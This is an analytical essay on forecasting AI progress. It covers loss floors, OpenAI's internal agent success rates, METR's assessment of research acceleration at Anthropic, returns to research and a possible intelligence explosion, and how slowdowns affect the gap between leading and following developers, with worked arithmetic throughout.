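Pachocki claims that smaller falls in loss will bring larger leaps as loss nears its floor. The arithmetic of long tasks is similar. Suppose a proof needs 200 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete the proof about 2% of the time. At 99% accuracy per step it would succeed 13% of the time, and at 99.5%, 37% of the time. Mathematicians who posed such problems would see almost no results for years and then many, even though the model had improved smoothly.

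The size of the leap would depend on the floor, which is unknown. Suppose that errors on a task fall in proportion to the reducible loss, and that OpenAI's loss falls from 0.76 to 0.69, in the middle of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. With a floor of 0.5, reducible loss would fall from 0.26 to 0.19, and the model could complete tasks about 1.4 times as long. With a floor of 0.65, it would fall from 0.11 to 0.04, and the model could complete tasks 2.75 times as long. Nobody has shown that errors on useful tasks follow reducible loss this closely, so the claim is possible but unproven.

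In OpenAI's post, Pachocki gives as evidence a list of abilities matched to losses. GPT-3.5, at 0.99, could converse fluently. GPT-4, at 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. What he calls "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8. He matched them after seeing what the models could do, and he acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which ability would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about AI risk, makes the same point more bluntly in a remark that thezvi quotes.

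The list doesn't show that smaller falls in loss bring larger practical gains, either. The loss fell by 0.08 between fluent conversation and useful reasoning, and by at least another 0.11 before the breakthroughs in cybersecurity and mathematics. Each 0.01 fall now brings a larger gain only if solving open problems is a much bigger advance than learning to reason. Many people would judge that it is, but the loss figures don't measure that.

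The list also doesn't show that lower loss caused the new abilities, because anything that rose steadily over those years, such as the company's spending on electricity, would correlate with them. The reinforcement-learning experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* suggest that lower loss helps, but o3's lead over GPT-4.5 shows that loss alone can't predict what a finished model will do.

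OpenAI could test the claim by giving several base models with different losses the same post-training and the same compute per answer. Before the loss reaches 0.70, Pachocki could also name the abilities he expects. He says he doesn't know what they will be, which makes the prediction hard to refute, since a new model can nearly always do something its predecessor could not. Microsoft's base model has almost the same loss on OpenAI's code as GPT-5.6 Sol, so comparing the two would be another test. If their abilities were very different after similar post-training, loss would be a poor guide to what models can do.

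### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Performance on any benchmark may still be a poor guide to ordinary work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

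In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) used these data and similar figures from Google to argue that popular forecasts are badly wrong. METR's tasks are too easy to measure the newest models' time horizons reliably, so Naam compared the companies' internal results with horizons estimated from ECI scores. At 80% success, the estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, implied horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's internal horizon.

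The gap widens if one compares the companies' results with the estimated frontier of 1 September 2026, which was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons were only about 12 and 9 minutes:

26.7 × 60 ÷ 133 ≈ 12

26.7 × 60 ÷ 177 ≈ 9

Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

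OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. In March, the odds of success were about 0.30 to 1 for the shorter tasks and 0.15 to 1 for the longer ones, so doubling task length halved the odds. In October, they were 0.85 and 0.54, so doubling the length cut them by 37%. If these patterns also hold for tasks shorter than these, and the middle of the shorter group is about 2.8 hours, the horizons are as follows.

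| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Rough horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6× |
| Rough horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |

The 80% figures agree well with Naam's conclusion that the horizon is short and slow to grow. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the four months METR has reported for benchmarks. Agents at OpenAI became much better at completing long tasks some of the time, but not much more reliable on short ones. The calculation extrapolates far from two data points, especially at 80%, so the contrast between the 50% and 80% horizons matters more than the exact minutes.

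One of the three objections Naam answers is that the ECI may not be the best basis for estimating time horizons. This affects the size of the gap, because he compares measured results with an estimate that METR has not confirmed. It matters less for the internal results, which are low whichever benchmark they are compared with.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it has published much less. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal records, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the underlying index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic's agents do better on everyday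 work.

The remaining objection is that some tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of the requests in a company's records could not succeed, perhaps because a researcher asked for something the data couldn't show, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%. OpenAI's 46% would correspond to 57.5% of the tasks that could succeed:

46 ÷ 80 = 0.575

A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore keep the 80% horizon at a few minutes while agents improved rapidly at everything else. The 50% horizon is less affected by these tasks, so it may be a better measure of how fast agents are improving. But someone who has to rely on the agent is affected by every failure, whatever the cause.

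*Research acceleration* covers tasks that staff chose to hand over to the models, and staff may have changed the mix of tasks as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Progress would look slower than it was if staff began to hand over harder tasks, and faster if they learned which requests work.

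### Why tests and work differ

METR compares the agents it tests with people who know little about a project, such as new hires or contractors. An employee who knows the code may finish in two hours a task that takes a contractor eight. If OpenAI estimated task lengths from the pace of its own researchers, part of the gap that Naam found comes from those researchers' greater familiarity with the code.

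METR's original tasks also leave out much of what makes work difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR had acknowledged: a computer can score every task, no other people or agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. Success on OpenAI's internal tasks rose as benchmark scores did, so the benchmark seems to track improvement in AI's practical ability while badly misestimating its level. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

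The kind of task affects the success rate at least as much as its length does. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives averages for broader groups of tasks: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The overall success rate could therefore rise without any improvement in the models if monitoring made up more of the work.

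METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

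These failures are consistent with Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up mainly in mathematics and programming. They don't yet show that judgment is improving slowly. METR would need to give the same tasks to several generations of models to measure a trend, and a model can improve but still score zero if its work is not yet useful.

### What would count as a practical slowdown

For the person using an agent, what matters is how much work is left. Suppose that a task takes six hours by hand, that checking the agent's result takes one hour, and that a failed attempt is worthless. At the 13% success rate of March 2026, using the agent takes more of the person's time than doing without it:

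1 + 0.87 × 6 ≈ 6.2 hours

At October's 35%, it saves about an hour:

1 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.9 hours

In this example, the agent is useless until its success rate passes 17%. Beyond that, each extra percentage point saves the same amount of time. Progress up to 17% would raise benchmark scores without helping the user, while a later gain of the same size could be worth a great deal.

The saving shrinks if people have to help. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to Fortune (2026). A capable model can also be frustrating to use. GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and reaches many benchmark scores at a much lower price than its rivals, but thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative reactions from people who struggled to explain to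 it what they wanted. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models pleasant to work with. Early reactions to a release are a biased sample, but time spent explaining a task reduces a model's practical value, and capability scores don't measure it.

METR has tried to measure such costs in a single unit, the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper than the human only below this budget. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, where people spend roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. These gains are small for agents that could spend up to $10,000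 per run, although they started from a record that contestants had already optimised 77 times.

To test for a practical slowdown, researchers would apply the same approach to a broad range of work. They would choose the tasks in advance, include many that agents can't yet do, and count the money spent on agents and all the human time spent on instructions, checking and repairs. Progress would be slowing if savings grew by less each year while most of the work still needed people. That last condition matters because savings must level off once agents do nearly all the tasks, just as accuracy levels off near 100%.

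A complete stall is easier to recognise than a slowdown. In a stall, new models would be no better than old ones at the work people still have to do themselves, however much computation they used. This would be true whether progress was measured in loss, percentages or hours, because the unit doesn't affect which model is better. OpenAI's success rates rose between March and October 2026, which is evidence against a stall unless the tasks became easier. But results from two dates aren't enough to tell whether agents were improving faster or more slowly than before.

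## Whether research effort can outrun diminishing returns

Even if efficiency can still improve a great deal, progress can slow because researchers tend to pick the easiest ideas first, so each improvement takes more work to find than the one before. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, argues that this pattern holds across many fields and that steady progress therefore requires ever more research. AI companies have so far supplied it by hiring more people and giving them more chips for experiments. Whether progress slows depends on how fast research effort grows and how much each increase in effort improves efficiency.

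### Returns to research

Economists summarise the second part in a single number, r. If doubling all the research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r, then r is the return to research. Epoch AI gives two easy cases. If doubling the effort doubles efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. With efficiency A and cumulative effort E both starting at 1, the formula is

A = E^r

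Take a year in which cumulative effort doubles. If efficiency triples, r is about 1.6. If efficiency rises only 1.5-fold, r is about 0.6:

ln 3 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.58

ln 1.5 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 0.58

Suppose a team of fixed size does the same amount of work every year. Its total work after t years is proportional to t, so efficiency grows as t^r.

| Year | Cumulative effort (years of work) | Gain that year if r is 1.6 | Gain that year if r is 0.6 |
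|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2 | 3.0× | 1.5× |
| 3 | 3 | 1.9× | 1.27× |
| 5 | 5 | 1.4× | 1.14× |
| 10 | 10 | 1.2× | 1.06× |

Progress slows whatever the value of r, although the formula sets no limit. The team's work doubles its cumulative effort in the second year but adds only a ninth to it in the tenth. To keep tripling efficiency every year with the higher return, the team would have to double its cumulative effort each year, which would take 256 times as much work in the tenth year as in the first.

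Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the common method of estimating r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. The first rate is very uncertain, and the second is at least as hard to measure, because a company could count its researchers, their pay, the chips they use for experiments, or some mixture. If efficiency triples while inputs double, r is about 1.6. If inputs actually quadrupled, because experiments also used far more chips, the same progress gives an r of only about 0.8.

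### When AI does the research

With human researchers, r determines how quickly a company has to expand its staff. If AI systems do all the research, better methods can let a company run more or better AI researchers on the chips it already has. People call runaway progress from this feedback a software intelligence explosion. According to METR's summary, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models whether such feedback could become strong enough to sustain itself.

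In the simplest model, research speed rises in proportion to efficiency and the number of chips stays fixed. Say the AI researchers need 12 months to double cumulative effort for the first time, and efficiency triples as a result. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but research now goes three times as fast, so it takes 8 months:

12 × 2 ÷ 3 = 8

If efficiency had risen only 1.5-fold, the next doubling would take 16 months:

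12 × 2 ÷ 1.5 = 16

| Doubling of cumulative effort | Time if r is 1.6 | Total efficiency gain | Time if r is 0.6 | Total efficiency gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 12 months | 3× | 12 months | 1.5× |
| Second | 8 months | 9× | 16 months | 2.3× |
| Third | 5.3 months | 27× | 21 months | 3.4× |
| Fourth | 3.6 months | 81× | 28 months | 5.1× |
| Fifth | 2.4 months | 243× | 38 months | 7.6× |

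When r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but research also goes twice as fast, so progress continues at a constant rate without more chips or people. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With the higher return, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within the first 36 months. That is impossible, so some limit that the formula leaves out would have to stop the process first.

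The model also leaves out the chips that AI researchers would need for experiments. Suppose that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that research speed rises with the square root of each. If efficiency triples while the number of chips stays fixed, research goes 1.7 times as fast. But with an r of 1.6, the next doubling of efficiency then takes twice as much work, so progress slows. In this version, r must be above 2 for progress to speed up. Better methods might also let experiments need less compute, which would bring that threshold back down.

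In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho notes that training efficiency determines how good a model a company can make, but the number of copies it can run depends on how much compute each copy needs, which falls at its own rate. Existing estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and Ho concludes that both an explosion and a feedback loop that fizzles out are plausible.

### How scale inflates the estimates

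Two corrections would move these estimates in opposite directions. Many of the estimates assume that efficiency triples each year. Ho now thinks the rate is closer to tenfold, which would raise r. If effort doubled in the same year, r would go from 1.6 to 3.3. But he isn't sure that progress was already that fast before the recent expansion of post-training.

The other correction lowers r. Some of the measured gain came from training old inventions at larger scale, as the experiments with transformers and LSTMs suggest. According to Ho, existing models of an intelligence explosion treat research effort, sometimes together with experiment compute, as the only source of progress. They therefore credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. If efficiency tripled while effort doubled, and half the gain on a logarithmic scale came from larger runs, research alone would have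 improved efficiency by the square root of 3, or 1.7-fold:

ln 1.73 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 0.79

The return to research effort falls from well above 1 to below 1. During an intelligence explosion with a fixed number of chips, only the part of algorithmic progress that comes from research would continue.

Ho doesn't think this rules out an explosion. AI researchers might find many improvements that work at any scale, find some that greatly raise ability without larger runs, or make better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. But he expects such discoveries to be hard, since people would otherwise have made them already, and the exercise made him think an explosion less likely than before. He still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement within one year at about 15%.

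Davidson replied in November 2026. He accepts that scale-dependent inventions count against an explosion, but thinks the effect is small given how companies probably measure their progress. His illustration, in which every number is invented, begins with a company that trains its best model in 2025 with 1e25 FLOP. In 2026 the company trains another with new methods and 3e25 FLOP. From the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, it works out that they would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the new model, so it reports a gain of about threefold:

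1e26 ÷ 3e25 ≈ 3.3

This is too high for predicting an explosion, because the new methods had three times as many chips to show their advantage. The company should instead ask how the 2026 methods would perform with 1e25 FLOP. In the example, the 2025 methods would need 2.5e25 FLOP to match that smaller model:

2.5e25 ÷ 1e25 = 2.5

If research effort doubled over the year, the correction lowers r from about 1.7 to 1.3, which is still above the simple threshold. A somewhat stronger dependence on scale would put r below it. For example, r would be 0.9 if the 2025 methods needed only 1.9e25 FLOP to match the smaller model.

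The bias also shrinks when a company measures more often. If compute triples in a year, it grows only about 1.3-fold in three months, so the newest methods gain little from extra scale before the company compares them with the previous set. The next comparison, three months later, uses those methods as its baseline, so any further benefit they get from larger runs doesn't count as new progress.

Davidson's arithmetic is sound, but the argument depends on a guess about what companies do. It also helps least with the published estimates, because Ho and colleagues' threefold figure is an average over more than a decade, during which compute grew by several orders of magnitude. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the corrected comparison. They would need either one extra training run with the new methods at the old scale, or a scaling curve from which to estimate that run's result.

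The NanoGPT speedrun offers some evidence without this bias, because contestants use the same eight chips throughout. METR examined the contributions since January 2025, most of which it considers original. The average percentage gain per contribution stayed steady, and the human effort behind each one seems to have stayed steady too. This somewhat surprised METR, which expected improvements to take more effort over time. At a constant 16 hours per 1% gain, doubling the speed takes about 1,100 hours each time. With an r of 1, every doubling would take twice as much work as the last.

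That would be remarkable if it held for AI research as a whole, but the evidence is thin. METR interviewed two contestants and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each contribution, but calls the model's estimates very speculative. Speed only about doubled over the period. Counting only contestants' own hours also leaves out the outside research they used and the help some got from AI.

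### METR's investigation at Anthropic

No public estimate of r comes from a laboratory where AI already does much of the research work. The nearest thing to one is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation that ended on 29 October. According to thezvi, which quotes the report at length, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements of efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and figures on compute and staff, and conducted about 15 interviews.

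METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's models had gained points on the AECI 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and this is the part of the evidence that outsiders can most easily assess.

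That result depends partly on models that the public can't use. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. Thezvi concedes that, from released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Epoch AI's index relies on public models, which may also help explain why it shows no comparable speed-up for the field as a whole in 2026.

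METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though Infobae notes that METR considers this estimate very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Researchers mostly used the models as assistants, and METR saw only early signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

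METR also warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate were 25% higher than that, the 1.9-fold acceleration would shrink to about 1.5-fold.

A more serious problem is that outsiders can't check the reasoning about causes. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what drove the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

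METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also criticised Anthropic's public risk report of August, which it said "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic makes the overall finding more credible, but the 80% figure still rests largely on trust.

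METR found no significant bottleneck in methods, chips, experiments or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. It therefore treated even faster acceleration as a significant risk but did not predict it.

### What a doubling requires of researchers

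To double the overall pace of progress, AI has to speed up research by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to show how much more. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted evidence.

Researchers improve efficiency, which is only one part of effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to supply all the extra progress. Cotra estimates that efficiency must grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty in METR's result. Labour, in turn, is only one of the inputs to better efficiency. If experiment compute matters as much as labour and doesn't grow any faster, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in research speed:

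2² = 4

3² = 9

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help researchers more and more to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that the speedup they need rises to about tenfold after several months, as if they lived through ten days for every day that passes outside the company. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because ten people working together don't get ten times as much done in an hour as one person.

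The first step depends heavily on how fast efficiency was growing before. If compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grew 15-fold. Doubling the pace on a logarithmic scale means growth of 15 × 15 = 225-fold. With compute still growing fivefold, efficiency would have to improve 45-fold a year:

225 ÷ 5 = 45

A 45-fold yearly gain is about 3.5 times as fast as before, and by Cotra's rule it would take 12 times as much labour. It is also far above almost all central estimates for the industry. Either Anthropic's methods were already improving much faster than threefold a year, or the index overstates how much effective compute the company's models gained.

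Staff surveys gave a result similar to Cotra's, perhaps by chance. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was double the figure they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered quickly and one person's extra output doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

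Kwa (2026) derives a much lower minimum from the amount of code written. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Code is only part of research, but every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming each line was worth as much as before. That assumption is doubtful because agents may write longer code than people do, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

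A real tenfold speed-up would also require the time a researcher spends on a given piece of work, including giving instructions and fixing the agent's mistakes, to fall to a tenth of what it was. If a fifth of the work still needed a person at normal speed, even an infinitely fast AI could speed up the whole only fivefold. A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 35% success rate on four- to eight-hour tasks, unless Anthropic's unreleased models are far better or its researchers get most of the benefit by working alongside them.

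### One fast year and a self-sustaining loop

Progress can double for a year even when returns to research are well below the threshold. Suppose r is 0.6 and a company normally doubles its cumulative effort every year by hiring, which improves efficiency 1.5-fold. Suppose AI then makes each researcher ten times as productive but never gets better at helping them.

| Year after the change | New effort | Cumulative effort | Efficiency gain |
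|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before | | 1 | 1.5× |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 4.2× |
| 2 | 20 | 31 | 1.9× |
| 3 | 40 | 71 | 1.6× |
| 4 | 80 | 151 | 1.6× |

Someone who measured only the first year would find efficiency improving 3.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, but almost all of the acceleration would be gone within three years. METR's finding is therefore good evidence that AI is speeding up research, but it doesn't show that r is above 1. To keep the faster pace, Anthropic would need its models to become steadily more useful to its researchers.

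Cotra thinks research effort may outrun diminishing returns. She writes that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. The polls suggest that help from AI was still growing in October, but she is extrapolating from about a year of data, and r, the return on research effort, is unknown.

Naam argues on the blog Noahpinion that the loop in which AI improvements lead to further improvements would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If strength means how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, a self-sustaining loop needs a strength of at least 1, and his estimate implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, one unit of progress leads to another 0.2, then 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25 units. If he is right, AI adds to what people achieve, but their effort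 is still needed.

Part of Naam's case is that AI can't yet do research alone. In OpenAI's data for the first seven months of 2026, models working without help completed only 86% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes, and such failures would add up over a whole research project. Anthropic's chart of its own research shows Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the tasks, but completing none autonomously. Naam expects autonomous self-improvement eventually, but doubts that it will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

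These facts are more compatible with METR's finding than they seem. AI can make people much faster and still be unable to finish a project without them, and METR found that most of the help at Anthropic was of this kind. The two sides disagree about how long people will remain necessary. As long as they are, the supply of skilled researchers limits the loop. If AI takes over the remaining steps, that limit disappears, and whether progress speeds up or fades depends on r.

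OpenAI's experience so far adds little support for a strong loop, since Pachocki credits the 2026 fall in loss mainly to long-term research and compute. His account and METR's may both be right, because they concern different companies and different measures. But his account does show that a laboratory can speed up sharply for reasons other than automation, which is why METR's redacted evidence about causes matters so much.

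The role of chips is also unsettled. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause at Anthropic, but compute can contribute to progress even when its growth doesn't speed up. The threshold for an intelligence explosion is based on a fixed number of chips, and no leading laboratory has yet had to work under that condition.

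## How a slowdown would change the gap between leaders and followers

If research effort does not grow fast enough to offset diminishing returns, the leading laboratories will improve more slowly, but so will the rivals that learn from them. Whether the followers catch up depends on why they are behind. Some have fewer chips, some learn new methods late, and many have both problems.

### Old abilities for followers, new ones for the leader

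In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that could correctly classify 93% of the images in a standard test. By 2021, it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes falls like this to cheaper chips and better methods, and distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model each year, so the developer with the largest budget can reach a level nobody has reached before.

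Suppose no developer can yet train a model with a certain ability. As methods improve, the largest investor trains one first, then a company with a moderate budget, and eventually a university group or an individual. By then the largest investor has a better model. In the simplest version of this scenario, budgets stay constant, everyone learns of new methods at the same time, and nobody uses a model that someone else has trained.

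A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute then needs methods ten times as efficient to match the leader's present model. If efficiency triples every year, that takes about 2.1 years. If it improves only 1.5-fold, it takes about 5.7 years:

ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1

ln 10 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 5.7

A slowdown in methods would therefore let the leader keep an ability to itself for more than three extra years. That could matter a great deal for an ability such as finding flaws in other people's software. Pilz et al. point out that the leader could also use the time to find and repair the flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

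The wait is much shorter if both developers keep buying chips. If compute grows fivefold a year, the follower's effective compute grows 15-fold a year before the slowdown and 7.5-fold after it. The slowdown then lengthens the wait only from about 10 months to about 14.

### Time behind and capability behind

One can also compare what the two developers' models can do on the same day. If a follower is always four months behind, the gap equals four months of the leader's progress. When the leader gains 15 points a year on the ECI, the gap is 5 points. When it gains 5 points a year, the gap is under 2:

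15 × 4/12 = 5

5 × 4/12 ≈ 1.7

By this calculation a slowdown helps the follower, whereas the previous one suggested it helps the leader. The results differ because the follower is behind for a different reason in each case. If it knows the leader's methods but has a tenth of the chips, it will take longer to reach a given ability when methods improve more slowly, but the tenfold gap in effective compute stays the same. If it needs four months to learn and reproduce the leader's work, it stays four months behind, but the leader makes less progress in that time.

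Now suppose that a follower has both problems, with a tenth of the compute and methods that are four months old. The leader's advantage in effective compute is 14-fold if efficiency triples each year and 11-fold if it improves 1.5-fold:

10 × 3^(4/12) ≈ 14

10 × 1.5^(4/12) ≈ 11

If budgets stay constant, this follower needs 2.4 years to match the leader's present model at the faster rate of algorithmic progress and 6 years at the slower rate. A slowdown therefore makes the follower wait longer to reach a given capability, but it also narrows the gap at any moment. The gap narrows only a little here because most of the follower's disadvantage comes from chips.

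In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models the follower's progress as a mixture of its own research and copying, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Suppose the leader gains 15 points a year, the follower's own research supplies 3, and copying closes 20% of the gap each month. With a gap of 5 points, copying supplies 1 point a month, or 12 a year, so the follower keeps pace. If both developers' research slows to a third of its former speed, copying has to supply only 4 points a year, and the gap settles at 1.7 points, though the follower remains four months behind.

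If the leader stops altogether, the follower catches up, but not in four months. Copying slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy. In this example, catching up takes about eight months:

ln(1 + 12 ÷ 3) ÷ 2.4 ≈ 0.67 years

The 12 and 3 are the yearly contributions of copying and research when the leader stops, and 2.4 is the yearly rate of copying. Gan applies a more elaborate version to a follower that is six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up. With as much compute as the leader, that follower would take only 4.4 months. These figures are illustrative, because the lag and the catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Still, they show that a rival that already has plenty of chips would catch a stalled leader sooner than one that doesn't.

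### Why small budgets might catch up

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT argue that diminishing returns will erode the advantage of large budgets even if leaders keep increasing their spending. Their model in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* starts from a scaling law much like DeepMind's:

L = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

Two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for about 1e20 FLOP. Each year chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and methods become 2.8 times as efficient. A developer that keeps spending $1,000 on each model therefore gains 3.9-fold in effective compute a year. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After t years, the gap in loss is

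0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

Both terms shrink toward zero, but the leader's term shrinks sooner. The gap therefore widens, peaks after a little over three years, and then closes. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with efficiency improving only 1.5-fold a year.

| Years after equal budgets | Leader's spending | Gap in loss, efficiency gain of 2.8× a year | Gap in loss, efficiency gain of 1.5× a year |
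|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 0.14 |

In the third column, the leader ends up spending 200 million times as much as the small developer for a loss only 0.03 lower. In an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Lynch concludes that "you can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long."

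Slower algorithmic progress postpones this convergence. The gap peaks later and about 50% higher, and after ten years it is more than twice as large. Small developers depend on better methods and cheaper chips, whereas the leader can also spend more. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that halting the leader's spending growth after five years made little difference. With their growth rates, the gap in year ten would be 0.06 instead of 0.09. In this model, slower algorithmic progress widens the gap more than a halt in the leader's spending growth narrows it.

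The timing is uncertain because it depends on the exponent. With the smaller exponent in Kaplan's 2020 scaling law, the gap takes about ten years to peak. The model assumes that everyone has access to the same chips and methods, and that all language models learn to predict the same kind of text. It may not apply to reinforcement learning or to language models that learn from text they generate themselves, because a leader could use these techniques to teach its models new skills instead of perfecting old ones.

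The evidence from past models on whether the gap is narrowing is mixed. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compared the best models with those that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use, and found that their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had become much closer. When they compared models by number of parameters instead, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. The price comparison shows that people with little money can use good models, but a large company may have spent heavily to train them.

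*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers' new models improved most in the areas where their previous models had lagged. Diminishing returns could explain this, since early gains are easier, but the researchers could not identify the cause from leaderboard scores. Chance may also contribute, because a model that scores unusually badly on a test will often have a successor that scores better even without special effort.

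### Where a lead lasts

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers and two colleagues, limits the claim. It proves that the gap eventually closes on any measure with a maximum, such as a test scored out of 100, because both models' scores level off. On a measure without a maximum, the gap generally closes only if performance grows more slowly than ln(ln C), where C is effective compute. This function grows extremely slowly. Squaring C from 1e25 to 1e50 FLOP raises it by only 0.69.

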